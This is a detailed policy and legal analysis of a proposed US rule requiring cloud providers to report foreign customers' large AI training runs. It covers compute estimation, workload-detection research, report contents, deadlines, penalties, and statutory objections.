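Customers can further limit what a provider sees, for ordinary security reasons, by encrypting files in storage and in transit. Encryption hides the files' contents but not their size or when they move.

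Confidential computing also protects data while a machine is working on it. According to NVIDIA, it stops an operator from reading the protected memory even if they control the hypervisor, the software that divides a machine into virtual ones. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) explains that the AI chip's protection works only alongside a similar feature in the machine's main processor, which treats the provider's administrators as untrusted. NVIDIA also offers a developer mode that turns on the chip's performance counters and turns off the security protections, which implies that a provider cannot use those counters when the protections are fully on.

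With bare-metal rental, the provider may have no software running on the machine, in which case it can't collect most data from inside it. The provider still has its billing records, and Heim and colleagues point out that it can also measure power consumption and the traffic between machines.

### From chip-hours to operations

Suppose a foreign customer rents 105,000 H100s in one data centre, slightly more than the interim threshold's cluster condition required. In 40 days it uses about 101 million chip-hours and, at $2 per chip-hour, pays about $200 million. To convert the chip-hours into operations, the provider also needs to know the chips' utilisation. Suppose it knows only that utilisation was between 20 and 50 per cent.

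An H100 performs about 3.6 × 10^18 operations in an hour at its peak 16-bit speed. The table multiplies that figure by the chip-hours and by either the lowest or the highest utilisation.

| Length of rental | Chip-hours | Operations at 20% | Operations at 50% | More than 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 50 million | 3.6 × 10^25 | 9.0 × 10^25 | No |
| 40 days | 101 million | 7.2 × 10^25 | 1.8 × 10^26 | Depends on utilisation |
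| 60 days | 151 million | 1.1 × 10^26 | 2.7 × 10^26 | Yes |

For this cluster, the range includes 10^26 operations if the rental lasts between about 22 and 56 days. The 40-day customer passes the threshold if its utilisation is above 28 per cent. The result is uncertain for any rental of 56 million to 140 million H100-hours. Below 28 million H100-hours, the provider can rule out a run of 10^26 operations in 16-bit arithmetic, because the chips could not reach that total even at full speed.

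The range is wider if the provider does not know the numerical precision, which does not affect the bill. With the faster 8-bit arithmetic at 50 per cent utilisation, even the 20-day rental could reach 1.8 × 10^26 operations.

Published rules of thumb need checking too. Heim and colleagues wrote that a customer would need around 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34 per cent utilisation to reach 10^26 operations. At the H100's dense 16-bit speed, about 38,000 would be enough under the same conditions. A provider that looked only for customers with at least 60,000 chips could therefore have missed some that exceeded 10^26 operations.

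Providers that record how busy the chips are can replace the assumed utilisation with a measured one. The total computation is still only an upper limit for any single model, since the customer may have trained several. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that total power draw limits the possible amount of computation only weakly, because the energy needed for one operation varies with the number format and other details that a power meter doesn't measure. They assumed an operator who was trying to hide work, so an honest customer's power readings should be somewhat more informative.

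### Training a model or running one

The 40-day customer might have used the chips to run a chatbot instead of training a model. If the chatbot were based on a model with 500 billion weights, it would need about 10^12 operations per token. At 20 per cent utilisation, the chips could produce about 72 trillion tokens in 40 days, or 1.8 billion answers a day if each answer took 1,000 tokens. Few services are that popular, but one that was would receive the same bill as a company training a model.

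The provider would have a better chance of telling a training run from a chatbot in use if it looked at records of chip use and network traffic. Heim and colleagues expected a large training run to keep its chips steadily busy, with regular patterns of traffic between machines and little communication with the internet. A chatbot exchanges messages with its users all day, and demand for it probably rises and falls with their waking hours.

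Some work falls between these two cases. A company might use a finished model to process millions of documents, with no users waiting for answers. Reinforcement learning counts as training, but much of it is running the model on practice tasks, so from outside it may look more like a service in use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the distinction between training and running models may stop being a reliable boundary for regulation as the two converge.

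### Cloud companies as record keepers

In October 2023, the month Biden signed his AI order, Egan and Heim (2023) set out a detailed scheme for using cloud companies' records to oversee AI development. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* proposed that providers verify the identity of any customer whose computing exceeded a threshold, keep records on that customer and report high-risk customers to the government. Egan and Heim acknowledged that Microsoft and others had already suggested applying banks' "know your customer" checks to computing.

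Egan and Heim wanted a threshold based on the total number of operations, because providers already bill by the chip-hour and can convert chip-hours into operations. The government would have reassessed the threshold periodically. They preferred this to a ban on renting advanced chips to Chinese customers. They argued that the United States permanently loses control of a chip once it is exported, whereas a provider can see how much computing a remote customer uses and can cut off access at any time.

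They also said that their approach required no trade-off with privacy, since providers already had the usage records. This is fair for a rule based on how much computing a customer rents, but less convincing for section 7.308, which depended on whether the customer was training a model, and what kind.

Heim and other researchers addressed that problem in *Governing Through the Cloud*, published in March 2024, while BIS was taking comments on its draft. The paper separates "compute accounting", which estimates how many operations a customer used, from "workload classification", which determines what they were for. It suggests that a provider first list its clusters that are large enough to train a leading model. The provider would then record what known jobs look like on them, either set technical limits or train a classifier (a program that sorts jobs into categories), and ask each large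 customer what it is doing. Staff would follow up when the classifier's result is uncertain or doesn't match the customer's answer.

Earlier classifiers had reached about 95 per cent accuracy on tasks such as telling apart ten types of AI model in a collection of more than 3,000 jobs. Heim and colleagues doubted that classifiers would be as accurate in commercial data centres, because the researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves on a few kinds of hardware. They added that even a 5 per cent error rate might be too high if each mistake could mean reporting an innocent customer to the government.

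### The experiments of 2026

Rahman and Tajdari (2026) have since tested the idea directly in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. They recorded about 1,400 runs on nine chip models, ranging from a laptop chip to the data-centre B200. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy. It also worked on chip models that were not in its training data, as long as nobody had disguised the job.

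The false-positive rate, which was 3.06 per cent, is more important for a provider. If a provider applied the classifier once to each of 1,000 customers, ten of whom were training models, it would probably identify all ten but would also flag about 30 others. About three-quarters of the flagged customers would therefore not be training models. Observing customers for longer would remove random errors, but the classifier would still flag a customer whose other work always resembles training. Checking only customers who had rented enough chips to reach 10^26 operations would help more, because the provider could then telephone each one that the classifier flagged.

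Rahman and Tajdari note that the classifier's cut-off can be adjusted. They expect a regulator to want to catch every training run, and a cloud company to care more about not flagging legitimate customers. Section 7.308 might have changed the company's preference, because it set penalties for failing to report but none for reporting too much.

The experiment used at most eight chips at a time, a tiny fraction of the number in a cluster that would meet the interim threshold. Training across many machines may be easier to recognise, because the machines have to exchange data in regular patterns. However, the results rely on readings that the customer cannot alter, and a provider may not have these when it rents out bare-metal machines. The classifier was also less accurate, sometimes much less, on kinds of disguised training that were not in its training data.

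With an external sensor, a provider does not have to trust the machine's own readings. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 kinds of other work. Their classifier separated training, running a model and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for AI models that were not in its training data. The most recognisable sign of training was the distinctive pattern of power use during the brief step in which the chip updates the model's weights. Some disguised training was again harder to detect. Fitting a probe to each of 105,000 chips would be a large undertaking, and nobody has yet shown that the method works across different models of chip.

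A meter on a whole building would be far simpler. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, roughly once a second, so the site's power draw rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method for tracking this rhythm as it speeds up or slows down. The method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate. The meter needed to take only two readings a second.

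A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent would still mean about three false alarms a day at a site that the provider checked every five minutes. Kimpson and colleagues dealt with this by combining the evidence from successive checks, which produced only three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a large training run. But their power data came from a computer model rather than measurements at a real data centre, and they had to construct the part representing chatbots and similar services themselves. The method also relies on detecting a regular rhythm in power use, and processing documents in bulk with a finished model can produce a similar rhythm.

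None of these methods measures how good a model is at hacking. A classifier that detects training also does not show whether the run will exceed 10^26 operations, so the provider would still need the estimate from chip-hours.

The information a provider can see becomes less useful when a customer divides a training run among several accounts or providers. A provider can combine its own records fairly easily, at least if it has linked the accounts to the same customer, but it can't see the whole of a run that is spread across several companies. Heim and colleagues suggested that providers share limited information, but recognised that this could expose commercial secrets and raise antitrust problems. They also thought that dividing a very large run would be difficult in practice, because few companies can supply enough chips.

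### Watching customers or asking them

Closer monitoring can expose innocent customers' confidential information. Rahman and Tajdari say their once-a-second readings preserve privacy because they show the physical effects of computing and not its content. More detailed measurements can reveal much more. Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies in which attackers used physical signals to recover the design and weights of AI models or to reconstruct text written by users. A provider that installed a probe to check whether a customer was training a model could therefore end up with recordings that contained the customer's trade secrets. Heim and colleagues ruled out the most direct method, inspecting customers' code and data, as unacceptable. Privacy law separately restricts what providers may disclose.

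BSA proposed requiring customers to report their own training runs. Customers have the best information, because they know the model's size, how much data they are using and whether they are training at all. An honest customer could report in one email what a provider might need weeks of measurements to guess. But a foreign intelligence service building a hacking model would have a strong reason to lie, and Commerce would find it harder to penalise a customer abroad than an American cloud company.

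A provider could also check whether customers are running the work they declare. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the electrical current of one H200 chip while it was idle or running a small AI model, and taught a program to recognise only that permitted work. The program then flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second periods in which the chip was training a model instead, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. It needed no examples of training, which is an advantage because training methods change.

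However, the check depends on the quality of the original recording. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recording, the alarm was on for 99.97 per cent of the chip's idle time. That mistake would be obvious, but other faults in the recording made the program miss training without any warning. Commercial customers also change their software often, and each change might require a new recording.

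Confidential computing might eventually offer another way to check a customer's training run. A chip could certify a chosen fact about a job, such as the amount of computing used, without showing the provider anything else. In 2024 Heim and colleagues considered this promising but not yet proven in commercial use, particularly for training.

Comparing large foreign customers' stated plans with records the provider already kept would probably have been enough for section 7.308. If a customer claimed to be running a popular chatbot but its machines exchanged almost no data with the internet, the provider would have had good reason to doubt the claim without reading any of the customer's code. A well-prepared liar might still have gone undetected, but the provider would at least have had a written statement to give investigators.

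## What the report would contain and when it would be due

A provider that knew of a covered transaction would have had 15 calendar days to send Commerce a report on the customer and the training run. Section 7.308(c) to (f) sets out the contents, the deadlines and the procedure for foreign resellers. The provider would have had to certify all the facts in the report, including several about the run that were not already in its files, though it would already have had most of those about the customer.

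### Facts about the customer

The provider would first report an individual's full legal name, or every name under which a company does business. For a company, the provider would also list its principal places of business, the country under whose laws it was formed, its beneficial owners, and the places from which it requested the training. The owners would include the "ultimate beneficial owner", a term that BIS did not define. It may mean the person who benefits from shares that somebody else holds for them.

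The report would also have included payment details, such as card and bank account numbers, customer and transaction identifiers, and cryptocurrency wallet addresses. The provider would have given the customer's email address, telephone number and IP addresses (the numbers that identify connections to the internet), with the date and time of each login or administrative action.

In the text reproduced by AGORA, the list is almost identical to the one in the customer identification programme, so most providers could have copied this half of the report from their records. A provider exempt from that programme might have had to gather all of this information within 15 days.

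The login records could have made the report very long. Twenty automated programs that each connected to the customer's machines once a minute would produce 28,800 logins a day. BIS may not have wanted all of these, because it asked for access records "related to ongoing verification" of the customer's ownership or control of the account, which could mean only the logins that help confirm who the customer is. The list would also be short if the provider filed before training began.

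### Facts about the run

The Bureau of Industry and Security asked for four kinds of information about the training run:

- the estimated number of operations
- the expected start and completion dates
- "training practices", including the chips used
- cybersecurity practices, meaning how the trained weights are stored and protected, and any security incidents or insider threats in the past four years that led to unauthorised access to model weights or source code, or to "other damages of major concern"

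The clause on chips, "the model of the primary AI used in the training run accelerators", is garbled. An accelerator is a chip designed for work such as AI training, so BIS almost certainly meant the model of the primary AI accelerators used in the run. A provider would have answered with a chip name such as "Nvidia H100". The rest of the item would have been harder to answer, because BIS did not say what else "training practices" includes. The term could cover anything from the numerical precision to the source of the training data, which many AI companies treat as a trade secret.

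BIS described a much shorter report in its introduction to the draft than the proposed regulation required. In the introduction, the provider reports only the customer's identifying details and the existence of the training run, and BIS asks the public what else, "if any", it should require. Biden's order set only the minimum contents, so BIS was allowed to require more, but anyone who relied on the introduction would have missed the items that providers found hardest to supply.

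BIS also left some obvious questions off the longer list. It did not ask how many weights the model would have, what the customer planned to do with it, or whether anyone would test its hacking ability. It also did not ask how many chips the customer was renting or where they were, although the provider would know both.

### Who has the answers

The table sorts the items by who is likely to have the information.

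| Item | Who has it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, contacts and payment details | Provider | The customer may have given false details |
| IP addresses and login times | Provider | There may be a great many |
| Beneficial owners | Customer | The provider can check only some owners in public registers |
| Chip model | Provider | None |
| Estimated operations | Customer | The provider can calculate only a range from chip-hours |
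| Start and completion dates | Customer | The provider knows when the rental starts and ends, not the training |
| Other training practices | Customer | The information may be secret, and BIS did not define the term |
| Protection of the weights | Provider and customer | Each controls only part of the security |
| Incidents in the past four years | Customer, or possibly nobody | A theft may have gone unnoticed |

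The trade groups, which had complained that providers cannot see customers' training practices, raised the same objection to the security questions. SIIA said that providers had no information about customers' "cybersecurity practices". The Consumer Technology Association (2024), whose members include makers and users of cloud services, said that providers generally could not see a model's safeguards. According to the US-China Business Council's *USCBC Comments on Bureau of Industry and Security*, customers would not store sensitive data with providers that could view their work.

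The complaint is fair about training practices and most of the security questions, but not about the whole report. SIIA itself says providers can see how much computing a customer uses and on what kind of infrastructure. They therefore know the chip model and can roughly estimate the number of operations.

The cloud provider and its customer share responsibility for protecting the model's weights. The provider guards the building and may encrypt the disks, while the customer decides which employees can download the model and may keep other copies elsewhere. A provider that described only its own security would therefore have given an incomplete answer.

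The question about past incidents is the hardest to answer. BIS did not specify whether it meant incidents at the customer, the provider or both. A customer also might not know that its model weights had been stolen, because a thief can copy the file and leave the original in place. A company that knows of no theft therefore can't be sure that none has happened. The question covers the past four years, so a company formed six months ago could say very little in response.

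Customers could also refuse to answer. SIIA thought many would, because the information was commercially sensitive, and pointed out that existing contracts probably did not oblige them to provide it. Providers would have had to renegotiate those contracts, which would have been difficult within 15 days. BIS did not explain what a provider should do if a customer refused. The draft requires "responses for each" item, and "the customer declined to answer" is arguably a response. BIS could have settled this by including a box for unknown answers on the form.

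### Three 15-day deadlines

The first report would be due within 15 calendar days of the covered transaction "occurring" or of the provider learning that it had occurred. BIS did not say which date applied if they differed. The later date makes more sense, since the duty to report depends on knowledge. On that reading, if a customer signed a contract on 1 June and the provider learned what it was for on 1 July, the report would be due on 16 July, not 16 June.

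The date of a transaction is also a little unclear, because the definition includes proposed deals. In BIS's first example, the parties have signed an agreement, so the signing date is the natural one to count from. If the customer signs two months before training begins, Commerce would then receive the report at least six weeks before training.

The deadline works less well when a customer signs a contract and starts training on the same day. In 2024, a cluster of 101,000 H100s would have taken about 29 days to reach 10^26 operations, so a report on day 15 would have arrived halfway through. Twenty thousand Rubin chips using 8-bit numbers can now reach that total in about 8 days, so the provider could file a week after the model was finished and still be on time. A revived rule would need a shorter deadline for such customers, or a requirement to report before training starts.

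The second deadline was for answering follow-up questions. After receiving any report, BIS could ask for more information on "activities or risks" that raised national security concerns, and the provider would have had 15 days from receiving the request to reply. BIS could then ask more questions about the reply, with no limit on the number of rounds. The draft also let BIS send questions to a foreign reseller, but set a deadline only for the American provider. It also wrongly cross-referenced the paragraph on the report's contents instead of the one on requests for information.

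The third deadline would give a provider 15 days to file a corrected report after learning that the original was "inaccurate when filed". The requirement would cover a customer's false name or an arithmetic mistake, but not a later change of plan. If a customer doubled the length of its training run a week after the report, the original would still have been accurate when filed.

Saying nothing about such a change would have been risky, however. In the enforcement section, BIS prohibited false or misleading statements and treated any statement made to it as "continuing in effect" until the person notified Commerce otherwise. A report could therefore become misleading if the number of operations it gave later turned out to be half the true number. Sending an update would have been safest, although BIS set no deadline for one.

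### When a foreign reseller is involved

If an American provider rented chips to a reseller in Jakarta, which then rented them to a customer that wanted to train a covered model, the reseller would have had to report first, because the provider might never deal with that customer. The reseller would have had 15 days from the transaction, or from having knowledge of it, to report to the provider. The provider would have had to file that report with Commerce within 30 days of the transaction.

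These deadlines work if the reseller knows about the training from the start, because it reports to the provider by day 15, leaving the provider at least 15 more days. But the provider's 30 days run from the transaction, even if nobody learns about the training until later. Suppose a customer tells the reseller it will use the chips to render animated films but trains a covered model from the first day. One of the reseller's engineers discovers this on day 40 while answering a support request, after the provider's deadline has passed.

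| Day | What happens | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The reseller and the customer sign their contract | The provider's 30 days begin |
| 30 | Only the customer knows about the training | The provider's report is due |
| 40 | The reseller learns the truth | The reseller's 15 days begin |
| 55 | The reseller reports to the provider on its last permitted day | The provider is already 25 days late |

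The provider missed its deadline ten days before even the reseller knew there was anything to report. The provider could argue in its defence that the general rule in section 7.308(a) requires a report only when the provider has knowledge. Commerce would probably have accepted this, but the sentence that sets the 30-day limit doesn't include that condition.

If the customer had really made films for 40 days and then changed its plans, the transaction would have become covered on day 40, and the provider could argue that it had until day 70 to report it. The draft would thus have given the provider more time than if the customer had lied.

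The timing is even less certain because the 15-day rule for the provider's own reports refers to knowledge held by "the provider or reseller". If that includes foreign resellers, the Jakarta company's discovery on day 40 would also start the provider's 15 days. The provider's report would then be due on day 55, which might be the day the provider first hears about the training.

BIS could have avoided this by giving the provider 15 days from receiving the reseller's report. In the example, the provider would have had to file by day 70. If the reseller had reported on day 42 instead of waiting, Commerce would have had the information by day 57.

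### Certifying a customer's answers

Each person filing a report would have had to certify that it was "true, correct, and complete". BIS seems to have borrowed the wording from *Reports of beneficial ownership information* (2024), a rule by FinCEN, the Treasury Department's financial crimes agency, that collected information on who owned companies. FinCEN's certification refers to the "report or application" because its rule covered both. BIS's version also includes "or application", although Section 7.308 covers only reports.

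The sentence suits FinCEN's rule better because a company reporting its owners is certifying facts about itself. A cloud provider would have been certifying another company's training methods and security record, often with no way to check them. When the customer bought through a reseller, the provider would have known even less, since it would have had to file the reseller's report on that customer.

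FinCEN was also more forgiving of mistakes. It allowed 30 days for corrections, and a company that met that deadline could qualify for legal protection if it also corrected the report within 90 days of the original filing. BIS allowed 15 days and offered no similar protection. Under the enforcement section of BIS's proposal, a provider could violate the rules by making a false statement "directly or indirectly through any other person", and the wording does not require the provider to know it is false. On a strict reading, a provider would be liable for passing on a customer's lie in good faith.

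A careful provider could have reduced the risk by attributing each answer to the customer. For example, "The customer states that it has had no security incidents" is true even if the customer is lying. But the report would still have been incomplete if the customer refused to answer. BIS could have solved both problems by having providers certify that a report was accurate to the best of their knowledge after reasonable inquiry. A provider that invented an answer would still have been liable.

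### Suspending a reseller

American providers could not have used section 7.308's penalties to make a foreign reseller report, but they could have stopped serving it, and in some cases the draft would have required them to. A provider that found evidence that a reseller was not complying would first have had to notify the reseller and ask for written confirmation, with evidence, that it was complying or had fixed the problem. If the provider later found that the reseller had not fixed the problem, it would have had to suspend service. It could resume only after receiving "adequate assurances" that the reseller would not break the rules again.

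BIS set no deadlines for these steps, so the provider could have given the reseller a week or six months to reply. By contrast, if a reseller failed to carry out proper identity checks, BIS would have required the provider to end the relationship within 30 days of knowing that the reseller had not fixed the problem. Section 7.308 should have included a similar limit, because without one, a covered training run could be over before these steps were finished.

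Suspension could also have cut off customers who had nothing to do with the unreported training run, because the provider would have had to stop supplying the reseller altogether. If the Jakarta reseller also hosted the websites of 2,000 small businesses, these could have gone offline because of one missing report. BIS could have let providers suspend only the reseller's access to advanced chips, at least at first.

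Customers who rented directly from an American provider would not have faced the sanction that resellers risked for withholding a customer's information. If a direct customer refused to answer questions about its training run, the provider would still have had to report the transaction, but section 7.308 did not require it to close the account.

### What a missed report could cost

The maximum civil penalty under IEEPA is the greater of a fixed amount and twice the value of the transaction. The Department of Commerce's *Civil Monetary Penalty Adjustments for Inflation* (2024) raised the fixed amount, originally $250,000, to $377,700 from 15 January 2025. It has not risen since. In *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, White House budget director Vought (2026) told agencies to keep the 2025 amounts because a government shutdown had prevented officials from producing the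 price data for October 2025.

The fixed amount of $377,700 would hardly ever matter for a large training run, because twice the value of the transaction exceeds it once a contract is worth more than $188,850. At $2 per chip-hour, a customer using 101,000 H100s would spend that much in under an hour. For a $50 million contract, the maximum penalty would be $100 million.

The value of the transaction is not always so clear. In one of BIS's examples, the covered transaction is an investment in a foreign company, paid partly in computing credits. If an American company invested $1 billion, including $100 million in credits, the maximum penalty could be $2 billion, even though most of the money had nothing to do with training. BIS called the whole transaction covered, but the provider could argue that only the credits should count. A free trial has no price, so the maximum penalty would be $377,700.

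These limits apply to each violation. A provider that missed the first deadline and then ignored BIS's questions might have committed two violations. Commerce would have had to explain any proposed penalty in writing, and the provider would have had 30 days to contest it. The Secretary would then have had 30 days to decide. If the provider did not pay, the government could have sued in federal court.

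Criminal penalties apply only to wilful violations. The statute, *Penalties* (2023) in the United States Code, allows a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. In its introduction to the proposal, BIS said that "intentionally or knowingly" breaking the rules could lead to criminal penalties. That sounds broader, since courts often take "wilfully" to require knowing that the conduct was unlawful, but the statute takes precedence. A compliance officer might face prison for deliberately hiding a training run from Commerce, but not for misreading the deadline. A separate federal law punishes knowingly and wilfully lying to the government with up to five years in prison.

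### A specimen report

Suppose that section 7.308 and the interim threshold are in force. A fictional Norwegian company, Fjellbekk AI, rents 10,000 Rubin chips in one American data centre for 26 days. At an illustrative $8 per chip-hour, this costs about $50 million. Fjellbekk plans to train a model with 650 billion weights on 40 trillion tokens, using 8-bit numbers. At that precision the cluster can perform up to 1.75 × 10^20 operations per second, which meets the cluster condition. It would not meet the condition with 16-bit numbers, but the provider decides to report because Biden's order did not specify a precision.

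The parties sign on 1 February, so the report is due by 16 February. The provider files this one on 12 February.

| Item | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Fjellbekk AI AS, also trading as Fjellbekk Language | Company register |
| Beneficial owner | Ragnhild Torvik, 62 per cent; no other individual owns 25 per cent or has substantial control | Customer; provider checked the shareholding |
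| Location | Office in Bergen; formed under Norwegian law; training request sent from Bergen | Company register; provider's records |
| Payment | Bank transfer; account, customer and transaction numbers attached | Provider's billing records |
| Contacts | Email addresses and telephone numbers of two administrators attached | Provider's account records |
| Access | Two IP addresses; 37 logins, with dates and times attached | Provider's login records |
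| Estimated operations | 1.6 × 10^26, based on the planned weights and tokens; provider's own range is 0.8 to 2.0 × 10^26 | Customer; provider's calculation at 20 to 50 per cent utilisation |
| Training dates | 1 March to 26 March | Customer; consistent with the rental |
| Training practices | 10,000 Nvidia Rubin chips; pre-training on text with 8-bit numbers; customer declined to describe its data | Provider for the chips; customer for the rest |
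| Protection of weights | Provider encrypts stored files; customer states that six employees can download the weights | Provider and customer; provider has not checked the number |
| Past incidents | Customer states that a contractor copied source code two years ago and that it knows of no theft of weights; provider knows of no relevant incident in its own systems | Customer and provider |
| Certification | The provider's compliance officer certifies that the report is true, correct and complete, and notes the question that the customer declined to answer | Provider |

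Commerce would learn who was training the model, and roughly how large the run would be, more than two weeks before it started. The draft rule does not require a column for sources, but without one an official could not tell which entries the provider had checked. The table omits the model's size because BIS did not ask for it. An official also could not tell whether the refusal to describe the training data was suspicious or an attempt to protect a trade secret.

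BIS would probably have had questions, and might have asked where Fjellbekk would keep the finished weights, who else would receive them, and whether the company planned to train the model further with another provider. If it had sent those questions on 20 February, the answers would have been due about a week into the training run. BIS might also have wanted the results of hacking tests, but the finished model would not exist until 26 March. The draft did not require a report when training ended, so BIS would have had to ask again then.

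## Legal, privacy and commercial objections

Trade groups, civil-liberties organisations, think tanks and at least one large cloud company commented on the draft in the spring of 2024. Nearly all endorsed the aim of stopping foreign hackers from abusing American servers, but few wanted section 7.308 as written. Much of their criticism was about the identity checks that the rest of the draft would have required for every foreign customer, and it is less persuasive against a duty to report a few very large training runs.

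### Who wanted what

Trade groups objected most strongly. NetChoice (2024), which represents online businesses, feared the reports would discourage AI research and wanted cloud companies to report actual malicious conduct instead. Voci (2024), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, asked the government to revise or rescind Trump's order on customer checks. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition, or i2Coalition (2024), thought the draft had "fatal flaws" and would harm national security.

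Other parts of the industry looked for a compromise. Microsoft wanted Commerce to remove "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements", Friedman (2024) reported in *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers*. BSA accepted that customer checks could play an important role if Commerce aimed them at the most capable models. In the joint letter published by CCIA, eleven associations, including Japanese and German industry bodies, asked Commerce to put the AI reports in a separate rule and consider limiting them to "countries of concern". A separate rule made sense because, as SIIA pointed out, government and industry had discussed the identity checks at length but had barely discussed the AI reports.

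Civil-liberties groups were mainly worried about privacy. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024) wanted Commerce to drop the AI reports or limit them to companies not covered by the main federal law on stored data. In *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* (2024), the Consumer Choice Center criticized the identity checks as a threat to free speech and commerce.

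At least one group wanted the rule to go further. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, proposed in its *Comment on the Commerce Department's Proposed Cloud Computing Rules* (2024) adding reports on foreign customers whose use of cloud computing could help non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Feldgoise and Dohmen took a middle position, supporting the identity checks but wanting the AI reports to wait for allies.

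### Emergency powers

IEEPA, the emergency-powers law behind both presidents' orders, lets the president demand records and reports on dealings in which foreigners have an interest, before, during or after they take place. Requiring reports is therefore an ordinary use of the law. American banks already file reports under it when they freeze a sanctioned customer's money.

*Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) argued that the draft exceeded IEEPA in two ways. First, the law does not cover purely American transactions, yet providers would have to check every customer to find out who was foreign. Second, Congress has barred presidents from using IEEPA to regulate "informational materials", and BIS had defined cloud services broadly enough to include networks that deliver websites to readers.

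Neither argument weakens section 7.308 much. The reports concern deals with or for foreigners, and a company renting out a huge cluster has good commercial reasons to know who its customer is. Even if a trained model's weights are informational material, as a lawyer could argue, the duty applies to the deal that produces them, and the customer would remain free to send the finished weights anywhere other laws allowed.

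The proposal's connection to the declared emergency is a more serious difficulty. BSA observed that Trump's order addressed the misuse of American cloud services, whereas Biden's was partly about managing their legitimate use. The emergency concerns hacking, but the proposal would also cover, for example, a Norwegian company that was only training a large language model. Commerce could answer that it cannot tell which training runs are dangerous until it knows who is behind them. Courts have usually given presidents wide latitude in responding to a declared emergency, so Commerce would probably have won this point while Biden's order stood. That latitude has limits, though, and for its proposal on weapons the Center for AI Policy relied on a different emergency, declared in Executive Order 12938 over the spread of weapons of mass destruction.

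The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) gives its powers to the president, so the Commerce Department also needs a presidential order delegating them. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security listed IEEPA, the National Emergencies Act, a 2019 order on technology supply chains and Trump's Executive Order 13984 as the legal authority for the proposed rule. The list omits Biden's Executive Order 14110, the only one of these orders that called for AI training reports.

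The missing citation to Biden's order was probably a drafting slip. BIS had explained at length that section 7.308 carried out the order, so the omission would not have misled readers, and BIS could have added the citation in the final rule. Trump has since revoked the order, so there is no longer an order in force to cite.

### Whether an interpretive rule can bind

BIS planned to set the technical conditions for covered models in interpretive rules, which need no public comment, but it called those rules binding. It seems to have wanted rules that it could issue quickly and that would still have legal force. However, federal agencies must normally ask for comment before making a binding rule, and the Supreme Court stated in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015) that interpretive rules do not have the force of law.

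The best defence of publishing the conditions separately is that their legal force would have come from the regulation. Section 7.301 provides that a model counts if it meets the published conditions, and the public could comment on that provision. The Bureau of Industry and Security also invited comments on how to set and update the conditions. But it proposed no conditions, so nobody could comment on whether the threshold should be 10^26 operations or 10^24.

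*Hoctor v. Department of Agriculture* (1996) suggests that this would have been a problem. A regulation required structurally sound enclosures for animals, and department officials had told their inspectors, without asking for public comment, that dangerous animals needed a perimeter fence at least eight feet high. A federal appeals court would not let the department enforce that height against an animal dealer with a six-foot fence. Eight feet was a reasonable choice, but nobody could work it out from the words "structurally sound", which seven or nine feet would have fitted equally well.

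A computing threshold has the same weakness, because no one can derive the number 10^26 from the phrase "large AI model". A provider facing a $100 million penalty could therefore have argued that Commerce had made a new rule without following the required procedure, and would have had a good chance of winning.

BIS could have avoided the risk by proposing a threshold in the draft and asking for comments on each later change. That would have been slow, perhaps too slow for a field in which the right threshold may fall several-fold in a year. The law allows agencies to skip public comment for good cause or where a rule involves foreign affairs, and Commerce might have relied on either exception for an urgent change. Openly invoking an exception would have been easier to defend legally than calling a new threshold an interpretation.

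### The Stored Communications Act

The Stored Communications Act (SCA) restricts what communications and computing companies can disclose about their customers. Congress passed it in 1986 as part of a wider law on government wiretaps, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Governmental Action Under the Stored Communications Act (SCA)* (2022). The companies it covers include those offering the public "computer storage or processing services", a phrase very close to BIS's definition of a cloud provider.

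The Stored Communications Act bars a covered company from giving the government a customer's records unless officials use the proper legal process or an exception applies. Salgado and Litt (2024), in *The Commerce Department's Stored Communications Act Problem*, argued that section 7.308 required disclosures that the Act forbids. Salgado, a former federal prosecutor who later ran Google's law-enforcement and security work, and Litt, a former top lawyer for the Director of National Intelligence, are not habitual opponents of government surveillance.

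BSA worked through the report item by item. The legal process it thought Commerce would need depends on the kind of information:

| Information in the report | Process needed, according to BSA |
|---|---|
| Name, address, telephone number, payment details, IP addresses and login times | Subpoena |
| Number of operations, training dates, training practices and security practices | Court order |
| Anything that reveals the substance of a customer's communications | Search warrant |

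CDT thought the IP records might also need a court order. BSA is probably right about most of them, because the Act's list of basic subscriber information includes session times and temporarily assigned network addresses. Either way, a regulation requiring every provider to submit reports is not a court order, and it does not look much like a subpoena.

In *Suzlon Energy v. Microsoft* (2011), a federal appeals court held that the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 protected a foreign citizen whose emails were on an American company's servers.

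Commerce could not simply have relied on IEEPA to override the Stored Communications Act. Salgado and Litt pointed out that courts ordinarily prefer the later, more specific law, and that IEEPA is a general law from the 1970s that predates the Act. Congress could have added an exception to the Act for emergencies declared by the president but did not. The Act's own emergency exception requires a danger of death or serious injury, and a contract for computing time does not present that danger.

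The exception for customer consent is more promising. CDT correctly said that it did not apply under the draft rule, but BIS could have required providers to include consent to reporting in their contracts for very large clusters. Customers who objected could have declined the contract. A court might still have asked whether consent counts if the government requires it, though that argument is stronger for a person opening an email account than for a company negotiating a $50 million contract through its lawyers.

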